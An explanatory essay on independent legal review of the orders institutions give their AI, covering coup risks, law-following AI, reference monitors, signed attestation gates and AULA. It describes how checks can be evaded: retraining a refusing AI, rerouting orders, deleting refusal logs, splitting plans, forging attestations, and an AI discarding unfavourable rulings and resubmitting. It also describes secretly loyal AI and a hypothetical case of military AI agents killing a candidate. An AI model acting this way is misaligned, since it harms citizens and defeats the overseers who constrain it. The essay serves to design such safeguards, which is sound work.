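# Independent legal review of the orders an institution gives to its AI

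## What independent legal review is and why it is proposed

In independent legal review of AI orders, a body or system outside an institution's control rules on whether the orders the institution gives to its AI are lawful. The institution may be a ministry, an army or a company. The serving AI is the system that carries out the orders, and the reviewer is the separate component that judges them. The reviewer's ruling on an order can be to approve it, refuse it, approve it with conditions, or refer it to a higher authority. A gate is the technical point that enforces rulings. It stops any action that lacks a valid ruling, usually by checking for a signed approval.

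The proposal responds to a worry that automating government could remove the officials who would have refused an illegal order. Nobody appears to have built a complete arrangement of this kind. The closest work is legal scholarship and policy analysis from 2025 and 2026, which relies on constitutional practice and invented scenarios. Evidence on how a reviewer would perform has to come from related fields, mainly courts, warrant systems, software engineering and tests of AI legal reasoning.

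### The ministry example

Suppose an AI serving an interior ministry carries out 10,000 orders a day. Nearly all are routine, such as renewing a residence permit, paying a supplier or moving a police officer to another shift. Then it receives an order to freeze the bank accounts of forty opposition legislators. The order cites an emergency statute that lets the ministry freeze assets it has reasonable grounds to connect with organised violence. The AI can send the instructions to the banks within seconds.

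The order appears to have a legal basis, since the statute is real and the minister has the power to use it. Whether it is lawful depends on facts it leaves out, such as whether the emergency is still in force, whether the ministry has evidence against each of the forty or only two of them, whether the constitution shields sitting legislators from such measures, and whether the minister wants to stop violence or to cripple the opposition before a vote. In a ministry staffed by people, the order would pass through a legal adviser, a head of section and the clerk who fills in the forms. Any of them could ask for the evidence, stall, resign or call a journalist.

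### What disappears with the officials

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. This need spreads power through a society because each of those people can decline to help. They argue that sufficiently capable AI removes the need, because a leader who can staff an army or a ministry with systems that obey one person no longer has to persuade people to cooperate.

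They do not expect such obedience by default. They expect strong pressure to make government AI follow the law, but they worry that this pressure will fail in particular ways. In two of their scenarios, it fails even though nobody is plotting when the systems are bought. In one, an army rushes to buy combat robots during a crisis, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In the other, a popular president demands systems that put presidential directives first and carry only minimal legal checks.

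Forethought also describes AI with secret loyalties and small groups with exclusive access to powerful AI. Legal review does less to address those dangers. A system that secretly serves its developer may act on instructions that never pass through the institution's order channel, so the reviewer would have no order to review.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that human subordinates expose abuses as well as resist them. The Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the My Lai massacre came to light because employees and officers spoke up, whereas engineers will design government AI to keep secrets. However, American soldiers carried out the killing at My Lai, so human subordinates failed to prevent that abuse before some of them exposed it. The argument for a reviewer requires only that officials sometimes refuse and that a leader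 has to take that possibility into account.

It is debatable how soon this will matter. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks it described depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time, and that the risk from obedient AI also depended on its being deployed inside powerful institutions. A year later, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter found that AI had not yet transformed how the US executive branch works, but they thought that existing systems or those under development could produce many of the structural risks they describe.

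### Law-following AI

The best-developed answer is to build the refusal into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the person they serve and break the law when the benefits outweigh the risks. A henchman often obeys the law because breaking it would be too risky. The article's preprint compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would endanger the cargo.

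The central scenario is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to send a secret order to kill the rival candidate to a team of military AI agents that specialises in cyber operations. The agents study the candidate's travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a legal duty to disobey the order, but no soldier receives it.

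Punishment after the event does little to fill the gap. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that courts cannot meaningfully punish an AI, while immunity doctrines often protect the government and its officers from suit. The longer article gives the example of a prison warden who deceives medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. A human warden can face a civil rights claim for damages. If the warden is an AI, the claim fails because the statute covers only a "person", and where the state itself has immunity, the prisoner may have no remedy at all. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore insist that the AI refuse before the act, and they suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if a specified evaluation proves that the agents follow the law.

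The proposal concentrates on core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, a narrower scope than its name suggests. It leaves open how much legal risk an agent may run. In the preprint, O'Keefe and colleagues held that an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that it judges may be illegal; in the published version they are only "open to the possibility". The amount of risk allowed is decisive for the frozen accounts, so somebody has to write a rule for what an agent should do when it puts the chance of illegality at, for example, 30 per cent.

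### What a check inside the serving AI leaves open

Suppose the ministry has bought a law-following AI, and the AI refuses the freeze. The ministry still operates the system, so its engineers may be able to remove the refusal by fine-tuning the AI, which means training it further on chosen examples. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against its original rules, and that technical staff routinely fine-tune models in their research. A test before deployment does not cover changes made to the model afterwards. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and checking regularly that it has not changed. This would expose tampering if someone outside the ministry held the fingerprint and did the checking.

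An even simpler option is for the ministry to send the order to another AI system that will carry it out. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson observes that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine tenths do nothing during a constitutional crisis. One system's refusal protects the legislators only if the ministry has no other way to get the order to the banks.

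The ministry can also influence the AI's judgment without altering the model, by supplying a legal interpretation. An AI judging whether the freeze is lawful will look for legal authority, and the ministry can give it a memorandum concluding that the statute covers legislators. Forethought expects leaders to craft such justifications with AI help. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel already issues legal opinions that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the office needs reform to stop biased opinions from clearing harmful uses of AI. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an unresolved question whether a law-following AI could reject an interpretation of the law that the president has issued for the whole executive branch.

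One reply is to have the AI predict what a court would decide. This ties its judgment to an authority outside the ministry, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court, which leaves little to base a prediction on. The AI also must not count an act as legal because a judge was bribed or evidence was hidden. Davidson would have the AI predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. He adds the good-faith condition so that the AI would not follow a court that had joined a coup.

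An AI's refusal is also easier to hide than a person's. Colleagues notice when a civil servant refuses an order and resigns, but if an AI refuses, the ministry can delete the log and try again minutes later with the order reworded or a claim of urgency added. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent parties to requests for help with a coup, which would let someone outside the ministry know about those refusals.

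These weaknesses depend on who gives the unlawful order. A junior official who wants to freeze a neighbour's account cannot retrain the ministry's AI, so a sound internal check will probably stop him. The minister, however, may be able to have the AI retrained. The case for a separate reviewer is therefore strongest when the person who might give unlawful orders also commands the people who maintain the institution's AI.

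### The case for keeping the check inside

One advantage of an internal check is that it is fast, because the serving AI can assess an order while it plans the work. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes consult human lawyers, but warn that doing so for every legal question would dramatically reduce its efficiency and make their proposal less attractive.

The serving AI also has more information than a reviewer, who reads only the order and its accompanying file. While freezing accounts, the AI may find that one belongs to a legislator's mother, or that the only way past a bank's refusal is to break into the bank's computers. The original order mentioned neither, so approval at the start would not catch them unless later steps also had to be reviewed. Law-following AI covers unlawful means as well as unlawful orders, so it reaches conduct that someone reading only the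 orders would miss.

Designers worry most that the reviewer could itself be corrupted. Forethought considers training AI systems to defer to a committee that interprets their rules, but finds the idea dangerous because, if powerful systems defer completely, the committee can stage a coup itself. Real courts lack that power. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would be unlikely to go along. A reviewer should therefore be able to stop the ministry's orders but not issue its own. A hostile reviewer could still paralyse the ministry by refusing every order, so control of the reviewer is a separate design problem.

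Both kinds of check are limited because they test only legality. Forethought notes that some acts that would help a coup may not technically be illegal. The reviewer would also have no ground for refusing the freeze if the legislature repealed the protections for its own members. The interviewer on AXRP raises the opposite problem with the example of the American break from Britain, which was unlawful, and Davidson concedes that AI bound to present law might lock in too much.

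On balance, the serving AI's internal check and the independent reviewer are both needed. The AI should refuse what it can recognise, quickly and in context, and the reviewer is there for cases in which the institution has a reason to defeat that refusal. A ministry that dropped the internal check because it had a reviewer would lose its only check on how the AI carries out approved orders.

### Separation of duties

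Outside review is based on separation of duties, the old rule that no single party may both start and approve a consequential act. James Madison gave a constitutional version of it in Federalist No. 51 (1788), one of the essays written to persuade Americans to ratify their constitution. Madison thought a division of powers on paper would not hold unless the people in each branch had the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in the others' appointments and pay.

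David Clark and David Wilson brought the rule into computer security in a 1987 paper that compared military and commercial practice. Military systems mostly guarded secrets, whereas businesses cared more about preventing false records. In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. For example, a payment program might release money to a supplier only after one clerk enters the payment and a second clerk approves it. A dishonest clerk acting alone could not pay himself, though two could if they colluded. The model also bars anyone who certifies the programs or changes the list from running those programs, since otherwise the first clerk could give himself the second clerk's role.

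The ministry's freeze order works like the payment. The minister enters it, the reviewer approves or refuses it, and the gate releases the instructions to the banks only after an approval. The ministry must also be unable to edit the list that names the reviewer. A law-following AI that the ministry can retrain is not an independent reviewer, however well it reasons, because the ministry would control the approval of its own order.

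Madison's part of the idea, that officials' personal ambitions lead them to resist one another, is harder to apply to an AI reviewer. The AI has no career to protect and no jealousy of the minister, so the people who govern it must supply the motive to resist.

### Three kinds of reviewer

A second AI system can review the orders if somebody other than the institution governs it. O'Keefe and colleagues foresee specialist "AI lawyers" that advise other agents at machine speed. Davidson suggests on AXRP that one company's AI might control a military robot while a rival company's AI can shut it down. Neither is quite a reviewer, because the AI lawyer only advises and the shutdown power is meant to catch secret loyalties, but the two ideas combined come close. Such a reviewer could read all 10,000 orders. Its value depends on how often it errs and whether it errs in the same cases as the institution's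 AI.

An outside legal authority is a human body, such as a court or a judicial commissioner, that rules on orders submitted to it. Forethought raises the possibility of letting a court veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. If an order targets legislators, a judge can demand the evidence against each one and rule with an authority that no software has, but she could not keep up with orders that arrived every nine seconds.

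A court feed is a machine-readable stream of court orders and judgments that the gate or another reviewer consults. It addresses a question from O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter's research agenda: whether engineers can design executive AI to comply automatically with court orders. If a court has already forbidden the ministry to touch legislators' accounts, the gate finds the order and blocks the freeze without new legal reasoning. If nobody has gone to court yet, the feed contains no relevant order, but that is not evidence that the freeze is lawful, so a court feed works best alongside one of the other two.

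### Advice or command, before or after

An advisory ruling leaves the institution free to proceed, but it still has some use, because a minister who overrides written advice creates a record that a court or newspaper may later find. If the ruling is binding, the institution cannot proceed without the reviewer's approval. Binding force is separate from independence. Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel bind the executive branch although they come from inside it, and an outside panel of jurists might only be able to publish its views. Full independent legal review requires a reviewer who is outside the institution and whose rulings bind it. In the ministry's case, such a reviewer might refuse the freeze, approve it only for the two legislators against whom the file holds evidence, or refer the question of parliamentary immunity to the constitutional court while the accounts stay open.

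Review can also come before or after the act. Reviewing orders beforehand prevents harm but delays lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. Later review doesn't delay the ministry and can draw on a fuller record, but it can only repair harm already done. American practice leans towards prevention where constitutional rights are at stake. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note that the preferred remedy is an injunction, a court order that forbids or stops the conduct. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn that AI makes this remedy less effective because the government may finish acting before a court can step in.

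Whether an order should be reviewed before or after it is carried out depends on how well its effects can be undone. If a ministry wrongly renews a residence permit, an auditor who samples last month's renewals can find the mistake and the ministry can correct it. If it wrongly freezes forty accounts two days before a vote of confidence, a court can release the money the following week, but the government may already have survived the vote.

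## Sending orders to the reviewer and enforcing its ruling

### Choosing which orders to send

Most of the ministry's 10,000 daily orders can go ahead without a ruling. Collecting evidence from several outside bodies takes time and engineering work, and Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, accepts that the effort may be disproportionate for routine operations. The designer has to decide which orders wait for a ruling and which only leave a record for an auditor to sample. A rule that required a ruling on one order in twenty would still send the reviewer 500 a day.

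Nobody seems to have tested criteria for this choice on government orders. Three sensible ones are how severe the harm would be if the order were unlawful, how fully and how soon somebody could undo it, and whether it raises a legal question that nobody has answered. Software can approximate legal novelty by searching earlier rulings for the same action, under the same statute, against the same class of person. If the search finds nothing, the order is new. Novelty wears off, so a ruling on the first use of a licensing power might cover the next thousand uses. A severe and irreversible order needs its own ruling every time, because its lawfulness usually depends on facts about one person. A ministry's orders might sort like this:

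| Order | Harm if unlawful | Can it be undone? | Legal novelty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a residence permit | Low | Yes, after an audit | None | Act, then sample |
| Freeze an account that a court has ordered frozen | High for the holder | Largely | None | Check the court order automatically |
| Suspend a business licence under a new power | Moderate | Partly | High | Ruling on the first case |
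| Deport a person | High | Rarely | Usually low | Ruling each time |
| Freeze the accounts of forty legislators | High | Not before the vote | High | Ruling each time, by a human body |

Salfeld-Nebgen lets the organisation that deploys the AI choose which actions need review. This suits his examples, a software team releasing code and a clinic prescribing controlled drugs, because both presumably want the control to work. But a minister who wants to freeze the legislators' accounts would rather take account freezes off the list. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause to AI companies that might run the legal infrastructure governing their own products. The principle applies equally to a ministry that decides which of its orders deserve scrutiny.

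The ministry still has to take part, since it knows best what its systems do. It could propose the list, and the legislature or the reviewer's governing body could approve it. After that, the ministry could add kinds of order freely but would need outside consent to remove any. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar restriction in Progent, a system that checks AI agents' actions against written rules. Progent requires approval before a policy can expand.

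If the gate relies on the ministry's description of an order, the ministry can also get around the list by calling a freeze a "temporary compliance hold". The gate should instead classify an order by what it does, such as telling a bank to block withdrawals. By default, it should send any kind of action that nobody has classified to the reviewer.

Blycha and colleagues describe an ancient version of such a list. In the Chinese state of Qin, a commander had to match his half of a bronze tally with the ruler's half before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but a commander may be tempted to send forty-nine troops to avoid it. Other people could see the beacon, and a ministry's emergency exception would likewise be safer if it required a public declaration rather than just the minister's claim of urgency.

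Sending the reviewer too many orders is also a risk. Blycha and colleagues cite a Gradient Institute report, written for an Australian government department, which warns that a high volume of cases tires human reviewers until they approve by reflex. Their own design narrows the AI's powers or requires a second approver when there are too many referrals. Such a rule would make it harder for a ministry to hide one unlawful order among hundreds of trivial ones.

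### The reference monitor

Sorting the orders achieves nothing if the serving AI can reach the banks without passing the gate. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a similar problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Barriers against outsiders did not help, because the threat came from an authorised user who could alter the operating system and switch off its controls. The minister is also an authorised user, so such barriers would not help here either.

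Computer scientists call the mechanism that checks every attempt to reach a protected resource a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's three requirements for it to AI agents:

- It is always invoked, so that no relevant access escapes the check.
- It is tamper-proof, so that whatever it governs cannot modify it.
- It is small and simple enough for people to show that it works correctly.

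*Ring-0 by Default* concludes that only defences outside the AI model can meet the requirements on bypassing and tampering. Telling the serving AI in its prompt to obey the reviewer would therefore not guarantee that it does.

The size requirement is a reason to separate the gate from the reviewer. Nobody can prove that a court or a large AI model will always judge correctly, but a gate can be simple if it does no legal reasoning and only checks that a genuine ruling matches the order. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, shows that engineers can prove a real system of this kind correct. *Agenra* (2026) applies the same approach to AI permissions, using a small core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. Its guarantees still depend on protecting the monitor and its path to the tools from modification.

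Testing is a poor substitute for such proof. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) observed that a team hired to break into a computer could reveal flaws, but if the team failed, the computer's security would still be unknown. Every team he knew of had succeeded. He also thought engineers had little chance of securing a system that they had not designed to be secure, which is a reason to specify the gate before the ministry buys its AI. Another danger is what he calls a "trap door", hidden code that a particular string of characters activates. An inspector is more likely to find one in a small gate than in a large system.

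*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows how a gate can work in practice. When the AI attempts an action, a monitor sends the action's type, details and context to a policy engine, which applies the written rules. The software releases the action if the engine allows it; otherwise, the software blocks it and the AI receives feedback. For web requests, the monitor can also add the login credential itself. In the ministry's case, the gate could hold the only credential that the banks accept, so the AI could not freeze an account without going through the gate.

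The gate's position also determines what it can stop. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors placed where an AI calls its tools detect only the actions it declares. A serving AI that could write and run programs might use one to contact a bank without declaring it. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor where data enter and leave the isolated system, and allows no other channel.

### The freeze order in the attestation protocol

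Salfeld-Nebgen's protocol gives such a gate evidence to check. It imitates how institutions govern doctors, who may reason as they like but cannot prescribe a controlled drug without a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence. The paper presents a proof-of-concept implementation but no trial, and it does not apply the protocol to legal review. Related designs have appeared at about the same time, including one in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which describes checking agents' actions at the moment they act as an active area of research.

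The serving AI delivers evidence but can neither forge it nor carry out the action itself. It first declares that it wants to freeze an account to a central hub, which controls whether the action can proceed. The hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the attestations it requires, which are signed statements by independent sources that particular conditions hold. The ministry should have to declare each of the forty freezes separately, so that it cannot use evidence against two legislators to justify freezing the accounts of the other thirty-eight.

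The AI then collects the attestations. Parliament's records office could state whether the emergency is in force, whether the account holder is a sitting legislator, and whether parliament has lifted that person's immunity. A court registry could state whether the ministry has filed evidence naming the holder. The reviewer would state its ruling. Each source puts its name, the identifier, an expiry time and its findings into an electronic envelope and signs all of it with a private key. If anyone alters the contents, the signature no longer matches.

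When the AI submits the envelopes, the hub makes four checks before it applies the policy:

- Signature: the hub checks each signature against a public key that it registered in advance. A memorandum from the ministry's own lawyers fails because they have no registered key.
- Binding: the identifier must belong to this request. The ministry cannot reuse an approval to freeze a gang leader's account.
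- Freshness: the attestation must not have expired, so the ministry cannot rely on last month's confirmation of the emergency.
- Completeness: every required attestation must be present. If the AI leaves out the statement that the holder is a legislator, the request fails.

The hub combines the verified facts and applies a fixed policy, which always gives the same answer for the same facts and denies the request unless a rule permits it. Salfeld-Nebgen writes his sample policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. A policy adapted to the freeze could read:

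```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"freeze_account",
  resource
) when {
  context.emergency_in_force == true &&
  context.evidence_names_holder == true &&
  context.ruling == "approve" &&
  (if context.holder_is_legislator == true
   then context.immunity_lifted == true
   else true)
};
```

The policy denies thirty-eight of the requests because no evidence names the holder. It denies the other two unless parliament has lifted immunity and the reviewer has approved.

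This policy covers only a plain approval. If the reviewer approves with conditions, the hub could use another option in the protocol, a capability token, which is a signed permit for a narrowly defined action. The token might allow a thirty-day freeze that leaves the legislator money for living expenses. If the reviewer refers the order to a higher authority, the gate has to hold the order until that authority decides. *Kairos* provides a staging area for held actions and notes that a monitor able to hold an action and release it later can enforce more kinds of rule than one that can only allow or block it. The monitor also has to notify the AI of a refusal, because otherwise the AI might continue as though it had frozen the accounts.

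The protocol needs some strengthening before it can serve as legal review. In Salfeld-Nebgen's sample envelopes, the signature covers the source, the identifier, the expiry time and the findings, but not the details of the order. The hub must therefore prevent anyone from changing the account number after the reviewer has ruled. The reviewer could also sign a digest of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. Blycha and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their design, which carries out only the exact act that a person approved.

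The hub records every decision in a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a code that depends on the earlier entries, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones. An outsider can check the signatures, apply the policy again and confirm the result. This makes it harder for the ministry to erase a refusal, but only if someone outside keeps a copy of the log. Otherwise, whoever runs the hub could rebuild the whole log without the refusal.

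The courier arrangement also lets the AI hide a refusal. Because the AI collects the rulings, it could discard one that goes against the ministry, declare the order again in different words and submit only the approval. The hub would then record a single approved request. To prevent this, the hub should log every declaration and the reviewer should send each ruling straight to the log.

The fixed policy also cannot determine whether the evidence amounts to "reasonable grounds". Salfeld-Nebgen designed it for facts that a source can look up, such as whether a licence is valid. The policy treats the reviewer's legal judgment as another signed fact, and the protocol enforces that judgment whether it is right or wrong.

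### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is broader. It is meant to establish who is responsible for an AI agent, what authority the agent has, and whether a particular act may proceed. It begins with a registry that links each AI system to an identified legal person and is independent of the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it. Each entry includes a cryptographic commitment to the system's identity and state. Like Forethought's digital fingerprint, this could reveal secret retraining, although the registry also allows entries for systems whose state is not fixed.

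The organisation attaches legal instruments to the registered system. These are contracts or policies that people can read and that also contain clauses a computer can apply, and they may include a legal context clause that brings in current legislation and court decisions. A component called the legal interlock first confirms that the running AI is the registered one. It then tests each governed act against the instruments before the AI performs it, and reaches one of four verdicts:

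- Allow lets the act proceed.
- Deny blocks it.
- Escalate sends it to a designated responsible person when the clauses cannot settle it or require a human decision.
- Forward sends it to the control plane, the system that holds the AI's current legal status, when the interlock lacks the information it needs.

When no rule can capture a standard, AULA lets the drafter keep it in ordinary language and pair it with a simple rule that need not mean the same thing. In the paper's example, an instrument requires an AI to act "as a good agent" and pairs this with a rule that it must call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. A human reviewer or another AI model can also judge the act against the original standard. For the freeze, the drafter could pair "reasonable grounds" with a rule that an investigator must sign a statement about each account holder. Forty identical statements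 would satisfy the rule, but a reviewer applying the standard could still send the order to a person.

AULA has a weakness as a form of independent review, because its interlock has no authority of its own and applies the clauses that the deploying organisation and any other party to the dealings have written into the instruments. The responsible person who receives an escalated act also answers for the AI's deployment. If the ministry wrote all the clauses and named one of its own officials as the responsible person, AULA would reliably enforce the minister's wishes without independent review.

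AULA includes a conjunction clause, which could give an outside reviewer a role. Under this clause, several separately run interlocks each hold part of a credential, and an act goes ahead only when enough of them have allowed it. Blycha and colleagues suggest requiring approval from both a commander and a legal officer before certain military engagements. But a legal officer belongs to the army, so independent review would require giving an outside reviewer a part of the credential that the act cannot go ahead without.

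Most of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the design because they work for Nooriam Pty Ltd, which has applied for patents on the architecture. Blycha, Myint and Schellie-Jayne Price also work for LexChip Pty Ltd, which has filed a related application, and they founded Stirling & Rose, whose publications the paper cites. The paper discloses these interests. It lists a threat model and empirical validation among its open questions. The threat model would have to cover an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records, colluding parties, and a malicious operator of the control plane, which are the dangers that matter most when the institution itself may act unlawfully. The researchers are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not yet reported results. The paper describes its statements that AULA may prevent particular failures "by construction" as design claims.

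The closest measurements come from a simpler task, giving public-sector advice. Blycha and colleagues report that Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of Flinders University put a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading AI models doing this task. Over about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. In an earlier study of ten models, a thinner layer narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. These results support putting rules outside the model, but neither study shows how well a gate would stop a determined ministry. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino also limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded AI that acts on its own.

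### Facts that change between the check and the act

Suppose the records office confirms at 11.58 that the emergency is in force, and its attestation is valid until 12.05. Parliament ends the emergency at noon. If the hub executes the freeze at 12.03, every check succeeds even though the order is unlawful. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an expiry time limits the gap without closing it. For facts that can change suddenly, he recommends giving the attestation a very short lifetime or checking again immediately before execution.

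*Kairos* narrows the gap by checking an action when the system is about to release it, which may be well after the AI proposed it. That would suit an order that has been before a constitutional court for days. AULA can withdraw an AI's authority by sending a revocation to its interlock. But an interlock that has lost contact keeps using its last copy of the rules until that copy expires, so a ministry might gain some time by cutting the connection.

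An expiry time on an attestation also doesn't end effects that continue after the act. If the ministry lawfully freezes an account on Monday and loses the legal basis for the freeze on Thursday, the money stays frozen. The order therefore needs an end date, or the bank needs an instruction to release the money when the emergency ends.

### Unlawful plans made of lawful steps

A ministry may also be able to divide an unlawful plan into orders that each look lawful. To leave parliament unguarded on the day of the vote, for example, it could issue two hundred orders that each move one police officer to another shift. Each order is routine and easy to reverse, so none would reach the reviewer. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his protocol does not prevent an agent from splitting a harmful goal into legitimate steps. He compares this to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing a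 drug for an illegitimate purpose, and suggests human review of unusual patterns.

A gate can catch some plans that are split across several orders if it tracks what earlier orders have done. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that stores the current state *s*. When the AI proposes an action *t*, the monitor calculates the resulting state, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*), and applies its policy to *s*′. If the policy blocks the action, the monitor discards *s*′ and stays at *s*. Otherwise the action proceeds and *s*′ becomes the current state. The state could include the number of officers assigned to parliament, and the policy could block any unreviewed transfer that would reduce it below fifty. If sixty officers were on duty and each order transferred one, the first ten orders would pass and the eleventh would go to the reviewer.

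This works only if someone has thought to count the officers. The gate also needs to see all the relevant orders, including those too minor to need a ruling. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that checks on an agent's history can link separate steps only if the monitor sees them. Otherwise, a government could avoid a limit on freezes by having the interior ministry freeze some legislators' accounts and the tax authority freeze the rest.

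Sharing records between institutions would help. AULA can combine records from many AI systems to find a transaction that breaks the rules as a whole even though each step obeys them, but only after the transaction has taken place. If the parties use end-to-end encryption, it also misses patterns that appear only in the content of their dealings. FORGE, which *From Intent to Execution Grant* surveys, can apply policies across several agents based on what they have already done. Using such a system here would give one monitor a view across government, and whoever controlled that monitor would learn a great deal about every ministry.

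### False statements with valid signatures

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. If an official at the court registry falsely attests that the ministry has filed evidence against a legislator, the envelope passes all four checks. The arrangement's security therefore depends on who holds the signing keys. Salfeld-Nebgen assumes the integrity of the sources, and says that a corrupted source or a stolen key defeats the protection for the conditions that source covers.

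A false statement can be about something other than the law. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address even though the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up. The same could happen with a directory of bank accounts. The reviewer might approve a freeze against a suspected trafficker, but the directory might supply a legislator's account number. The reviewer should therefore rule on the account number as well as the name, and the bank should confirm that they match.

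The institution should not be the only body attesting to a fact that helps its case. A designer could require two bodies to attest to the most important facts, each with its own access to them, since two bodies that copy from the same ministry database add little. Labelling a source as official can also do harm. Blycha and colleagues report that Kereopa-Yorke and others found that a system which presented every registered source as authoritative was more vulnerable to malicious instructions planted in those sources than ordinary retrieval was. An additional integrity check and another required field in the model's answer removed the problem in the cases they studied.

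People sometimes catch problems that a signature check would miss. Blycha and colleagues cite the Chinese historian Sima Qian's account of a general, Jin Bi, who received an order with a matching half-tally but still doubted it because the circumstances of its arrival did not fit. A gate with a fixed policy would have accepted the tally. A reviewer might doubt such an order too if the designer let it see when the order arrived, who sent it and what other orders came with it.

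### A gate on the institution's own machines

Most designs for controlling AI agents treat the agent as the possible attacker and trust the organisation that runs it. *Agenra*, for example, assumes that the agent cannot change the policy or issue approvals, and leaves the surrounding application to define the tools and issue approvals. In legal review, the organisation may be the attacker. If the gate runs on the ministry's servers, the minister could have administrators replace the software, register a false public key for the reviewer or give the AI another route to the banks, even if the AI itself could not tamper with the gate.

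Letting outsiders inspect the gate remotely would partly solve this problem. Salfeld-Nebgen describes how secure hardware can prove that a computer ran a particular piece of approved code. The reviewer could require such proof from the gate before issuing a ruling. This would show that the gate was running the approved code, but would not rule out a second connection that bypassed the gate.

For the freeze, the gate would be safer at the banks. Each bank could check for the reviewer's signature and refuse any freeze that lacked it, whichever ministry or AI sent the instruction. AULA uses a similar rule between organisations, each of which refuses to deal with an AI agent that cannot show valid authority. The banks would need a legal duty to refuse, because a bank that depends on the ministry for its licence might otherwise give in.

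Many orders never pass through an outsider who could refuse them. An army that orders its own drones to fire controls the sender, the network and the weapon. Blycha and colleagues propose building the rules into the device's hardware, so that withdrawing authority stops the machine. A device without communications would follow the last rules it received while they remained valid. They acknowledge that an AI agent that is only software can't be tied to a machine in this way, because its operator can move it to other computers. An institution that runs its AI on its own computers and acts through its own equipment can therefore bypass a software gate unless an outsider controls something the action needs, such as a credential or the device's hardware.

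## Using a second AI system as the reviewer

A gate enforces the reviewer's rulings whether they are right or wrong, so the arrangement depends on the reviewer's legal judgment. Only a second AI system could review all 10,000 of the ministry's daily orders, but nobody appears to have tested one in this role. The closest evidence comes from legal question sets, experiments in which AI models grade text, and research since the 1980s on running several versions of a program side by side.

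### What the reviewer reads and returns

The reviewer has to see the order exactly as the gate will release it, including the account number, the action, its duration and the statute the ministry relies on. It also needs the signed attestations and the ministry's evidence against each account holder. The reviewer's governing body should choose the collection of statutes and judgments that the reviewer consults. The ministry can add a memorandum from its own lawyers, but the reviewer should weigh it as one party's argument. The designer should withhold the serving AI's opinion of the order from the reviewer, because a reviewer that starts from that opinion may repeat any mistakes in it.

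The reviewer returns a ruling, its reasons and a level of confidence. For the two legislators against whom the ministry has evidence, it might refer the freeze to the constitutional court because nobody has decided whether immunity covers bank accounts. The reasons should name each provision and fact behind the ruling, so that an auditor can find a faulty step. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes argument graphs, which represent a legal argument in symbols so that people can analyse its logic step by step. Researchers have used them on US trade secret law and on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

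Software should also check that every provision cited in the reasons exists and is in force. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that only about half of the legal provisions AI models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. This check would catch the invented provisions, but someone would still have to check whether the real ones support the ruling.

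The confidence figure helps decide how much legal risk to accept. Let *r* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order and *D* the harm of stopping a lawful one. Stopping the order does less expected harm than carrying it out when *rH* > (1 − *r*)*D*, which means *r* > *D*/(*D* + *H*). If wrongly freezing a legislator's account is nineteen times as bad as delaying a justified freeze (an invented ratio), the reviewer should stop any freeze it considers more than 5 per cent likely to be unlawful. For a permit renewal, where the two harms might be equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

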